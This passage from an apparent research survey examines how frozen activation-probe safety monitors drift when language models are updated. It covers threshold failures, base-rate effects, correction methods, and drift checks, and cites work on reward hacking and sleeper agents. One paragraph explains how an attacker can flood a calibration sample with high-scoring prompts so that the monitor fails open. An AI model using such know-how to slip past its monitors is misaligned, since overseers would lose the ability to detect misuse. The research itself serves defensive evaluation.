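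The realism of such a simulation depends on how its noise level is defined. For an embedding of length 1 with 4,096 coordinates, a noise level of 0.02 turns the embedding by about one degree if 0.02 is the length of the whole noise vector. If 0.02 is the standard deviation in each coordinate, the noise vector has a length of about 1.28 and turns the embedding by about 52 degrees. Under either definition, random noise is a poor model of fine-tuning, which moves related prompts in similar ways and left most of the ranking intact in all three experiments on language models.

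Developers can also shift a frozen probe's scores on purpose by fine-tuning the model against it, which can leave the feature readable by other methods.

In earlier research on image classifiers, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found a similar split between scores and features. For *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, they took classifiers that recognised many classes and fine-tuned them on only some. Accuracy on the remaining classes collapsed, even though the network's features still separated those classes well. Their scores had become too low compared with the scores of the classes used in fine-tuning, and adding a constant to the low scores restored much of the accuracy.

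## How changed base rates affect thresholds and probabilities

The experiments so far scored the same prompts before and after an update. In deployment, the traffic can change too, for example because a fine-tuned model attracts new users. If only the share of harmful prompts (the base rate) changes, the false-positive and false-negative rates at a fixed threshold stay the same, because each is measured within one class of prompts. But the fraction of flagged prompts that are harmful changes, and probabilities calibrated to the old base rate become wrong. If the team sets its threshold from live traffic, a change in the base rate can also move the threshold and raise the false-negative rate.

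### Precision

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. With π as the base rate,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this to the earlier example with normal distributions, in which the probe catches 83.2% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of benign ones, for 10,000 prompts a day.

| Base rate | Harmful prompts | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
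|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 8% |
| 1% | 100 | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 416 | 84 | 95 | 81% |

The probe misses 16.8% of harmful prompts in every row, although the number of misses grows with the number of harmful prompts.

Weaker detectors do much worse when harmful cases are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for attacks that take control of an AI agent. One has an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its true-positive rate is only about four times its false-positive rate, compared with 83 times in the example above. If 2% of the agent's runs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. If 0.1% are attacks, the calculated precision is 0.4%.

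Security teams have long had this problem. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

A probe's probabilities depend on the share of harmful prompts in its training data. Half of Shire and Kim's training prompts were harmful, far more than a deployer would expect in ordinary traffic. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) describes the same mismatch in medicine, where researchers often train a classifier on equal numbers of patients and healthy people. The standard correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its share in the new data to its share in the training data, then rescales the results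 so they add up to 1.

With two classes, the correction is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and in logistic regression they equal the score s. With π₀ as the base rate in the training data and π₁ as the new one,

new log-odds = s + ln(π₁/(1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀))

If half of the training prompts were harmful, the last term is zero. At a base rate of 1%, the correction then subtracts 4.6 from the earlier example's score of 1.2, and the probability falls from 77% to 3.2%. At 0.1%, it subtracts 6.9 and the probability falls to 0.3%.

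If the team adds the same number to the threshold too, the probe flags the same prompts as before. With a fixed probability cut-off, the probe catches a smaller share of harmful prompts as they become rarer, because a prompt then needs a higher score to reach the cut-off. If the team in the example has accurate probabilities and flags every prompt that is at least 50% likely to be harmful, it misses 40% of harmful prompts at a base rate of 1% and 67% at 0.1%.

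#### The label-shift assumption

The correction is valid only under label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines this as a change in the class shares p(y) while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the disease causes the same symptoms as before.

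A team rarely knows the new base rate, so it has to estimate it. Saerens and colleagues use the base rate in the training data as their first estimate. They correct the model's probability for each new example to match that estimate, then take the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate. They repeat these steps until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data, they trained a neural network on equal classes and applied it to data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7%, and the corrected probabilities raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. An error of nearly five percentage points is tolerable in that case, but it would make the estimate useless if the true base rate were 1%.

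The method also needs accurate initial probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues got the best results in their tests on image datasets when they first recalibrated the classifier on held-out labelled data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a newer method that still assumes both accurate probabilities and unchanged distributions within each class. After a model update, a frozen probe may satisfy neither condition. An update that adds 0.7 to every score roughly doubles the predicted odds of harm for every prompt, which is the same change the correction would make if the real odds had doubled.

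Another method uses only the share of traffic that the probe flags:

base rate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Lipton and colleagues prove that an estimator of this kind works even with badly calibrated probabilities, but it requires the two error rates to stay the same. Suppose the example probe used to flag 1.82% of traffic and now flags 2.64%. The base rate may have doubled from 1% to 2%, or the update may have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.83%. Shire and Kim note that a team monitoring the flagged share cannot tell these two causes apart unless it also knows the base rate and the change in detection.

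### When the mix of harms changes

Under the label-shift assumption, harmful prompts form one class with a fixed mix, but a probe usually detects some kinds of harm better than others. Suppose it catches 93% of fraud requests and 44% of weapons requests, and harmful traffic is 80% fraud and 20% weapons. It then catches 83.2% of harmful prompts overall. If the proportions reverse, it catches only 53.8%, so the false-negative rate rises from 16.8% to 46.2% even though the probe, the base rate and the false-positive rate have not changed. The prior correction would not help, because it adjusts only for the total share of harmful prompts.

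*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses this problem by dividing each class into subclasses and estimating their new shares from unlabelled data. The method assumes that only these shares change. This could be true when harmful examples shift from fraud to weapons, but not when they include a kind of harm that was absent from the training data.

The mix of benign prompts also affects the false-positive rate. Suppose 90% of benign prompts are everyday requests, of which the probe flags 0.5%, and 10% are security questions, of which it flags 5.5%. The overall false-positive rate is 1%. If security questions grow to 30% of benign traffic, the rate doubles to 2%. On live traffic, this would look the same as a threshold that flags too many prompts after a model update, even if the model had not changed. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of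 Hijacked LLM Agents*, three detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, and the mix of harmless runs affected precision as much as the attack rate did.

A team could set a separate false-positive limit for each group of prompts, because a limit on the overall rate does not guarantee the same limit in every group. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies how to choose alarm thresholds for activation monitors, makes this point but does not claim to control each group's rate, because several of its test groups had too few examples to set and check a threshold.

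### Alert budgets

Human reviewers can read only a limited number of prompts, so a team may flag a fixed share of all traffic. If it flags the highest-scoring 1% of 10,000 daily prompts, reviewers get 100. At a base rate of 1%, a perfect probe would catch all 100 harmful prompts, and the example probe would catch about 71. If the base rate rises to 5%, there are 500 harmful prompts but still only 100 flags, so even a perfect probe would catch only 20%. The example probe comes very close to that limit, and its false-negative rate rises from 29% to 80%. Nearly every flag is now correct, so reviewers might conclude that the probe has improved.

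*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) avoids this by setting the threshold on benign traffic alone, which fixes the false-positive rate regardless of how common misuse is. It argues that limiting the share of benign traffic flagged is equivalent to limiting the share of all traffic flagged in deployment, where misuse is rare. This is true only if misuse is much rarer than the target false-positive rate. With a target of 1%, the example probe flags 1.08% of all traffic at a base rate of 0.1%, but 1.82% at a base rate of 1%.

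A threshold set on benign prompts makes the review workload unpredictable instead. When the base rate rises from 1% to 5%, the example probe's daily flags rise from 182 to 511. If reviewers can read only 182, almost two thirds of the flags go unread. Unless the system blocks flagged prompts automatically, many harmful prompts still get through.

### Carrying the threshold's rank across an update

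Shire and Kim tested quantile transfer, a correction that uses unlabelled traffic to move the threshold after an update. They scored 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, on the old model and counted how many reached the old threshold, T. They then set the new threshold at the same rank among the updated model's scores. If 14 prompts reached T, the new threshold is the 14th-highest score.

The correction works if the base rate stays at 1%. In the nine first-phase tests on released updates, the false-positive rate after the correction was 0.98 to 1.09 times its target. But when 5% of the traffic after the update was harmful, the corrected probes caught only 20.5% to 32.0% of harmful prompts.

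Detection drops because the correction keeps the number of flagged prompts fixed when the base rate rises. On Aegis 2.0, at a base rate of 1%, the old probes flagged about 10 of the 990 benign prompts and 4 of the 10 harmful ones, 14 in total. At a base rate of 5%, 50 of every 1,000 prompts are harmful, but the correction still allows only 14 flags, so detection cannot exceed 14/50, or 28%. On WildGuardMix, the probes flagged about 7 of the 10 harmful prompts and 10 benign ones, so the limit is 17/50, or 34%.

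| Harmful share after the update | Dataset | Approximate limit on detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Aegis 2.0 | 28% | 20.5–22.9% |
| 5% | WildGuardMix | 34% | 31.2–32.0% |
| 25% | Aegis 2.0 | 5.6% | 3.7–5.0% |
| 25% | WildGuardMix | 6.8% | 6.1–6.6% |

At 5%, the false-positive rate also fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, which is low enough to count as failing open. The correction caused this failure, and would have caused it even if the update had left every score unchanged.

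A fall in the base rate does less damage. If harmful prompts disappeared from the traffic, benign prompts would fill all 14 or 17 places, and the false-positive rate would rise to about 1.4% or 1.7%.

An attacker can exploit the limit on how many sampled prompts can score above the threshold by sending high-scoring harmful prompts while the team collects its sample. When such prompts made up 1% of the sample, the corrected probes still caught 15.3% to 48.9% of harmful prompts. At 2%, the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts, because 20 planted prompts are enough to reach the limit.

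### Re-estimating the input standardisation on live traffic

Restandardisation corrects the probe's input. The team runs prompts through the updated model, computes a new mean and standard deviation for each activation coordinate, and uses them in place of the old ones. The weights w, the offset b and the threshold T stay the same.

When Shire and Kim did this with traffic that was 1% harmful, the false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on Aegis 2.0 and 22 to 24 times on WildGuardMix. Using only benign prompts had a similar effect. Each version was worse than no correction in eight of the nine tests. The exception for the traffic version was Mistral's chat update on Aegis 2.0, where the uncorrected rate was already 15 times its target.

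The overshoot happens because the probe's original means came from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. An activation exactly at the mean scores b, so b was originally halfway between the average benign and average harmful scores. When the means come from mostly benign traffic, an average benign prompt scores about b instead. The correction therefore raises benign scores by about half the distance between the two classes' average scores, while the threshold stays the same.

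This also explains why WildGuardMix did worse. Its probes separate the classes more widely, so half the distance between them is larger. For normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.917, typical of the Aegis 2.0 probes, corresponds to a distance of 1.96 standard deviations. Raising every benign score by half this distance would make the false-positive rate about 9 times its target. The same calculation for an AUROC of 0.97, typical of WildGuardMix, gives about 16 times the target. Shire and Kim measured a larger increase for WildGuardMix, but the calculation ignores the new standard deviations and any effect of the update itself.

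The false-positive rate came much closer to its target when Shire and Kim used the probe's original training prompts, half of which were harmful. A sample with a larger share of harmful prompts would lower the scores, so the probe would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful prompts.

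## What published reports of successful transfer measured

A paper can correctly report that a probe works on a new model even though the probe's old threshold fails there. AUROC cannot rule out such a failure. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can show that something went wrong, but it combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms in one number. Only the false-positive and true-positive rates at the old threshold show directly whether that threshold still works, and few transfer studies report both.

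### Eight successors of four base models

The most direct claim of success comes from Tsatsos, who trained probes on four base models in October 2026, using prompts from XSTest, and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One successor is the reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from the base model, and the other is the chat model that the base model's developer released.

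Tsatsos split XSTest into eight groups, each with one or two types of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. In each of eight rounds, Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups, chose the layer using only those seven, and tested the probe on the eighth. A second test used 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign, 655 toxic prompts from the same benchmark, and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The OR-Bench AUROC in the table measures how well the probe separates the toxic prompts from the harmful-sounding but benign ones. Rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, each of which points from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

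| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest AUROC on base | Change | OR-Bench AUROC on base | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.747 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.747 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.669 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.024 |
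| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.702 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.840 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | +0.006 | 0.840 | +0.011 |

The probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the base models. The individual XSTest figures are uncertain. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval runs from −0.045 to +0.039, and the real uncertainty is larger because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts. Tsatsos therefore claims only that the observed accuracy was similar, not that equivalence was proven. Agreement across four model families and two test sets is stronger evidence than any one interval.

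The rotations look large but are not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by about as much as the safety directions.

A rotation also costs less than the angle suggests. For normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the two class means, in standard deviations, is

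d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

If rotation by an angle θ were the only cause of loss, and both classes formed round clouds, the old probe's d′ would be cos θ times that of a refit probe. On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the refit probe has an AUROC of 0.881, or a d′ of 1.67. A rotation of 34.9° would leave 82% of that d′, for an AUROC of about 0.83. The old probe reached 0.875, keeping 98% of the d′. On the other three distilled models it kept 88% to 95%, also more than cos θ. Part of the rotation may be at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the scores. The chat models showed no consistent pattern.

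A uniform shift in the scores cannot be detected from any of these figures. It doesn't change AUROC, and it cancels out of the rotation, as it does from the cosines that Varshney examined.

Tsatsos left out successors trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone because they would have been too easy a test. In a preliminary run, their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. These models had barely changed, so the result can't show whether the probe would still work after a larger change.

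### More false alarms at the default threshold

Tsatsos also counted how many prompts the probes flagged at logistic regression's default threshold, a score of 0, which corresponds to a predicted probability of one half. On the base models, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. They flagged 29% of the alarming but benign prompts on both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, 35% on Llama-3.1-8B and 42% on Qwen2.5-14B. On the distilled successors, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts.

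Tsatsos gives the successors' figures only as a range, from 38% to 68%. The share must have risen on at least three of the four models, since those three started at 29% or 35%. No model started above 42%, so the share must have risen by at least 26 points on the one that reached 68%. That model's false-positive rate on these prompts more than doubled if it was one of the two that started at 29%, and otherwise rose by less than a factor of two.

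AUROC on the same prompts falls only slightly, so the likely cause is that scores rose for toxic and benign prompts alike. If so, the probes would also catch more toxic prompts. For example, if scores were normally distributed with an AUROC of 0.70, a shift that raised false positives from 35% to 68% would raise detection from 64% to 89%. This explanation remains a guess because Tsatsos does not report how many toxic prompts the probes flagged on any successor, or how many benign prompts they flagged on the chat models.

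Shire and Kim provide the missing measurement, false alarms at a frozen threshold, for one of the eight successors, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Both they and Tsatsos tested the update from the base model to this version, using prompts fed in as bare text. AUROC rose by 0.017 and 0.024 in Tsatsos's two tests and by 0.004 in Shire and Kim's. But after the update, Shire and Kim's frozen 1% threshold flagged 2.15 times as many ordinary benign prompts as before, and 2.03 times as many safe XSTest prompts (95% range 1.81 to 2.28). The two probes differ in their training data, the tokens they average over and the penalty on large weights, so the scores of Tsatsos's probe might not have shifted as far. Still, Shire and Kim's results show that AUROC can rise after this update even when false alarms double.

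### New prompts or a new model

A threshold can also fail because the prompts are new, and this explains some of the most striking results in transfer papers. Tsatsos tried a second threshold, which caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts but only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Tsatsos measured this drop on the base models, so an update did not cause it.

Tsatsos attributes the drop to toxic OR-Bench prompts scoring lower than unsafe XSTest prompts. The second threshold may also have contributed, because it was probably set using the scores of the probe's own training prompts. The probe for this test had trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights tends to score its training prompts more confidently than new ones. At a threshold of 0, the same probes caught at least 59% of the toxic prompts, so the second threshold, which caught fewer, must lie above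 0. If it had been set on held-out XSTest prompts, where the AUROC was about 0.9, a threshold that catches 90% of unsafe prompts would normally lie below 0.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, also saw a threshold fit one set of prompts too closely. Their probes detect attempts to extract private information that an AI agent should not share with the person asking. For example, an insurance agent may learn about a patient's latest hospital visit but not the rest of the patient's medical history. For conversations with several turns, they chose the threshold on one style of attack and then tried other styles against the same models. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probe took up to seven turns to detect every attack in two of the unfamiliar styles. With a threshold of 0, it took at most five, but one benign conversation triggered the alarm for longer than with the original threshold.

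Shire and Kim cite two more studies in which the inputs change and the model stays the same. *Measuring the wrong thing* (Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that F1 at a frozen threshold on internal harmfulness scores can fall more than the scores' AUROC. In *Confidently wrong* (2026), Biswas set the thresholds of prompt-injection detectors to give 1% false positives on clean prompts, then tracked the detectors' actual error rates as the attacks changed.

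Researchers have to score the same prompts on both models to isolate the effect of an update. Tsatsos did this for the alarming but benign prompts, so the change of model caused the rise in false alarms on the distilled models. The drop from 90% to 19–34% comes from the prompts and the choice of threshold. Tsatsos advises recalibrating the threshold on every new dataset, but the rise in false alarms is a reason to recalibrate it for every new model too.

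Tsatsos also trained a text-only classifier on short character sequences from the same XSTest prompts. It reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on OR-Bench. The classifier doesn't read the model's activations, so updating the model cannot change its scores. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's 0.03 lead on OR-Bench is a small benefit given that its threshold needs checking after every update.

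### Studies with other measures

Das and Fioretto also tested their single-prompt probes on fine-tuned models, with less success than Tsatsos. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its chat version. Accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. Two other updates, to the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B and to a 7B model for programming, gave similar results. Das and Fioretto take this as a sign that the direction for privacy violations had changed, and advise retraining the probes after fine-tuning.

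The fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the ranking got worse. Half of Das and Fioretto's prompts were malicious, so a shift that pushed every score below the threshold would give 50% accuracy even with a perfect ranking. Their second measure, the difference between the scores of malicious and benign prompts, is more informative because a uniform shift cannot change it. This difference became noisier across layers on the chat model, so a uniform shift probably doesn't explain the whole fall in accuracy. They do not state whether they kept or re-set the threshold on the new models, and they do not report separate rates of missed attacks and false alarms for these models.

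The probes may also have been unusually fragile. The insurance dataset contains 16,000 pairs of a prompt and a patient profile, but only 80 different prompts. Das and Fioretto made sure that no pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same prompt could appear in both with different profiles. A probe can then score close to 100% on the original model by recognising the wording of the prompts. When Shire and Kim applied a harmfulness probe to the same 7B chat update, its AUROC rose slightly and its false-positive rate changed by no more than a factor of two.

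In an anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, researchers followed frozen probes through three stages of training in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They compared each frozen probe with a refit probe by AUROC and by the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. Most of the gap between the frozen and refit probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives implies a new threshold for each model, as do Duan's recall figures.

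Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, kept one threshold. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. For each of three models, they trained one LoRA adapter on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary Alpaca instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into features and trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two adapters apart. They then applied the classifier to new adapters trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples, and flagged every response whose average predicted probability reached 0.5.

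Compared with GPT-4o's judgements of the same responses, the flags had F1 scores between 0.760 and 0.946 on the mixed adapters. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the reward hacks caught, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. A movement of scores across the threshold does affect F1, but F1 doesn't show its direction. With 100 reward hacks, a monitor that misses 18 and raises no false alarms has an F1 of 0.90, and so does one that misses none and raises 22 false alarms.

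F1 also depends on the base rate. On Llama, it rose from 0.760 for the 5% mixture to 0.946 for the 50% mixture. If the 50% adapter hacked more often, F1 could have risen even with the same error rates. The score of 1.000 on the ordinary adapters is also hard to interpret, because F1 is zero divided by zero if an adapter never hacks and the monitor never flags it. Wilhelm and colleagues show that the monitor generalises to some degree, but their mixtures lie between the two adapters it was trained on, which makes the test easier than transfer to a new model release.

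Research on representations often doesn't need a threshold. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar in both. Researchers could also use the base model's direction to change the post-trained model's activations and influence its behaviour. The direction for refusal differed more and transferred poorly. These findings describe what the models share and don't imply that a monitor's alarms would remain accurate.

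The same caution applies to two earlier results that Tsatsos cites. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) examined models with deliberately planted hidden behaviour. Directions that revealed this behaviour transferred between models with different hidden goals when the models shared a base model, but not across different base models.

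Transfer can also fail in ways that any ranking check would detect. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training in all six pairs tested, although the information remained fully recoverable. Rotating the activations back restored about half of the lost performance, and restoring the rest required a more general linear correction. An abstract from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, similarly cites simple transformations of the representation as a partial cause of poor transfer from some base models to fine-tuned ones.

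The table brings together the studies that carried a probe or a direction to another checkpoint, including those from earlier sections.

| Study | Update | Measure | Threshold on the new model | Error rates at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Base to distilled and chat | AUROC, shares flagged | Kept at the default of 0 | Only false positives on alarming prompts, distilled models |
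| Das and Fioretto | Base to chat and programming models | Accuracy, score differences | Not stated | No |
| Anonymous, OLMo-3 and Qwen3 | Three training stages | AUROC, detection at 1% false positives | Re-set, as the measure implies | None in Shire and Kim's summary |
| Wilhelm and colleagues | New mixtures of LoRA training data | F1 | Kept at 0.5 | Only combined in F1 |
| Du | Base to post-trained | Similarity of directions, interventions | Not needed for the claim | Not needed for the claim |
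| Duan | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | AUROC, recall at 1% and 5% false positives | Re-set, as the measure implies | No |
| Bakker and Louizos | Quantisation, LoRA, QLoRA | AUROC | None | No |
| *The base case* | Training checkpoints and fine-tunes | Ranking, false-positive rate | Kept from a 5% target | Yes, for false positives |
| Shire and Kim | 16 released updates, nine LoRA runs | AUROC, both error rates | Kept from a 1% or 5% target | Yes |

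### How often a success could hide a failure

Shire and Kim ran 18 tests on released updates. All 18 would have counted as successes in a paper that reported only AUROC, but 11 failed at the 1% target, ten with more false alarms and one with more missed detections.

The count of 11 in 18 can't be generalized to the published literature, because the updates are not a random sample and some share a starting model. The direction of a failure also depends on which tokens the probe reads. Shire and Kim tested probes that read the last position or the whole prompt, so it is unclear whether their count applies to Tsatsos's probes, which average over the last eight tokens. Estimating a rate for the literature would require a systematic review with each study's error rates at the old threshold, which few of the studies in the table report.

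Researchers who left out these rates could still add them with little work if they kept the scores. They would choose a threshold on the old model's benign scores and count the prompts that score above it on the new model. Tsatsos has released code and result files, so that study is a natural place to start.

### What developers disclose about production probes

Kramár and colleagues evaluate their Gemini probes at a threshold chosen on validation data, so their results measure performance at a real operating point as well as how well the probes rank examples. But a threshold that works on one version of Gemini provides no evidence about how it will perform on the next, which is what a developer needs to know when it replaces the model in a commercial product.

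Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a version of AUROC that focuses on low false-positive rates, but it still measures ranking and would not detect a uniform shift in scores. "Representation re-use" in their title refers to reusing the main model's activations, not to keeping an old probe and threshold on a new model.

These evaluations do not show whether Google or Anthropic re-validates the threshold after each model update, so we cannot infer that either company leaves it unchanged.

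Shire and Kim cite Berlin's procedure from computer security. Berlin notes that retraining a security detector changes its scores, so at each release he recalculates which score corresponds to each false-positive rate on benign data. This keeps a customer's chosen rate the same. A developer of language models could make a similarly useful disclosure about its probes by publishing the false-positive rate at the old threshold on the new model, the prompts used to measure it, and any change to the threshold before release.

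## How well different checks detect the drift

After an update, a team can check its old threshold with benign prompts, labelled harmful prompts or live traffic. The benign prompts originally used to set the threshold are usually the easiest to use, and the team can measure the false-positive rate with them. It can measure the false-negative rate only with labelled harmful prompts. Shire and Kim compared five checks on the same updates. Two of the checks estimate the false-positive rate from benign prompts, and each detected more than 90% of the cases in which that rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC detected 2%.

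| Check | Data needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | Stored benign prompts | A changed false-positive rate | Changes in harmful scores |
| Estimated-rate check | Stored benign prompts | A changed false-positive rate | Changes in harmful scores, some changes in the tail |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Stored benign prompts | Any broad change in benign scores | Changes in harmful scores, changes confined to the tail |
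| AUROC-based rule | Labelled benign and harmful prompts | A worse ranking | Shifts common to all scores |
| Activation similarity (CKA) | Any prompts | A change in how activations differ between prompts | Shifts common to all activations |
| Flagged share of traffic | Live traffic | More or fewer flags | Whether the model or the traffic changed |
| Detection at the old threshold | Labelled harmful prompts | Missed detections | False alarms, new kinds of harm |

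### The estimated-rate check

The simplest check is a direct count. The team runs its stored benign prompts through the updated model and counts how many reach the old threshold, T. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, about ten reached it before the update, so the result depends on very few prompts. The estimated-rate check, which Shire and Kim propose, uses all 1,000 scores:

1. Take the prompts' scores on the old model and compute their mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
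2. Score the same prompts on the updated model with the frozen probe, and compute the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
3. For each model, work out what share of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation lies above T.
4. Divide the new share by the old one.

As a formula, with Φ as before,

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

The check flags the update if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim average G over their five probes.

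In the earlier example with a threshold of −0.35, the mean benign score rose from −5 to −4 and the standard deviation from 2 to 2.2. The share of benign scores above the threshold grew from 1.0% to 4.9%, so G is about 4.8 and the check flags the update.

Unlike the two-moment model, this check uses one set of benign prompts to assess the false-positive rate on another. It also assumes normal tails. If real scores have a different shape, dividing one tail by the other cancels only part of the resulting error. Suppose benign scores follow a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, and an update lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations. The false-positive rate then falls from 1% to 0.58%, which is within the factor-of-two limit, but G is 0.41, so the check raises a false alarm.

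Shire and Kim saw many such false alarms when they added constant shifts to the updated models' scores. The check still detected 95.1% of the damaged thresholds but correctly passed only 56.8% of the others. At least 80% of the false alarms came from downward shifts, and a direct count raised fewer false alarms on those shifts. Heavy tails are a plausible cause, since the upper tail was heavier than normal in eight of nine tests. But one of the four predictions Shire and Kim had derived from this explanation failed, so they do not consider it confirmed.

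### Results over 156 layers

The main comparison uses the 156 combinations of test and layer from the first phase of released updates. A combination counts as damaged if the frozen threshold failed open or closed on separate test prompts. On average over the 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, about 103 were damaged and 53 were not. Sensitivity is the share of damaged combinations that a check flags, and specificity is the share of undamaged ones that it passes.

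| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | Damaged but missed (of 103) | False alarms (of 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated-rate check | 0.918 | 0.898 | 8 | 5 |
| Direct count | 0.936 | 0.886 | 7 | 6 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.966 | 0.543 | 4 | 24 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.479 | above 0.898 | 54 | 5 or fewer |
| AUROC-based rule | 0.019 | 1.000 | 101 | 0 |

The estimated-rate check and the direct count performed almost equally well. Shire and Kim give no intervals for these figures, so the small differences don't show which is better. Even the direct count makes mistakes because it uses different benign prompts from the ones used to define damage. If the false-positive rate has risen by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1, two samples can easily fall on opposite sides of the limit.

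The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of benign scores before and after the update, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. With 1,000 scores on each side, a gap of about 0.061 is significant at the usual 5% level. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.15 standard deviations produces that gap, but raises a 1% false-positive rate only to about 1.5%. This sensitivity to small shifts explains why the test raised so many false alarms.

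The same test can miss damage in the tail. In the earlier example, where 2% of benign prompts began to score like harmful ones, the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 2.6%, even though the cumulative curves can differ by at most 0.02. The estimated-rate check would give a ratio of 2.0, which is its cut-off, while a direct count on a large sample would give 2.6.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence, which estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data by counting the examples whose confidence is above a chosen cut-off. Shire and Kim adapted it to the probe's threshold. The adapted check missed more than half of the damaged combinations, but it ranked damaged above undamaged ones slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so a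 better cut-off for flagging damage would probably have made it competitive.

The estimated-rate check made most of its mistakes on moderate changes. It detected nearly every damaged layer after the Mistral and Gemma-2 chat updates, which changed the false-positive rate a lot, but only one of about three after Qwen2.5's chat update. It also wrongly flagged two of the three undamaged layers in the update from base Llama-3 to base Llama-3.1. Its sensitivity was 0.860 at the nine selected layers, which are the ones a team would use.

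Changing the limits made little difference. If an update counts as damaging only when it changes the rate at least fivefold, and the check uses the same limits, the pooled counts from the nine tests give a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.94. Raising only the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.67 produced six more flags, all on undamaged combinations.

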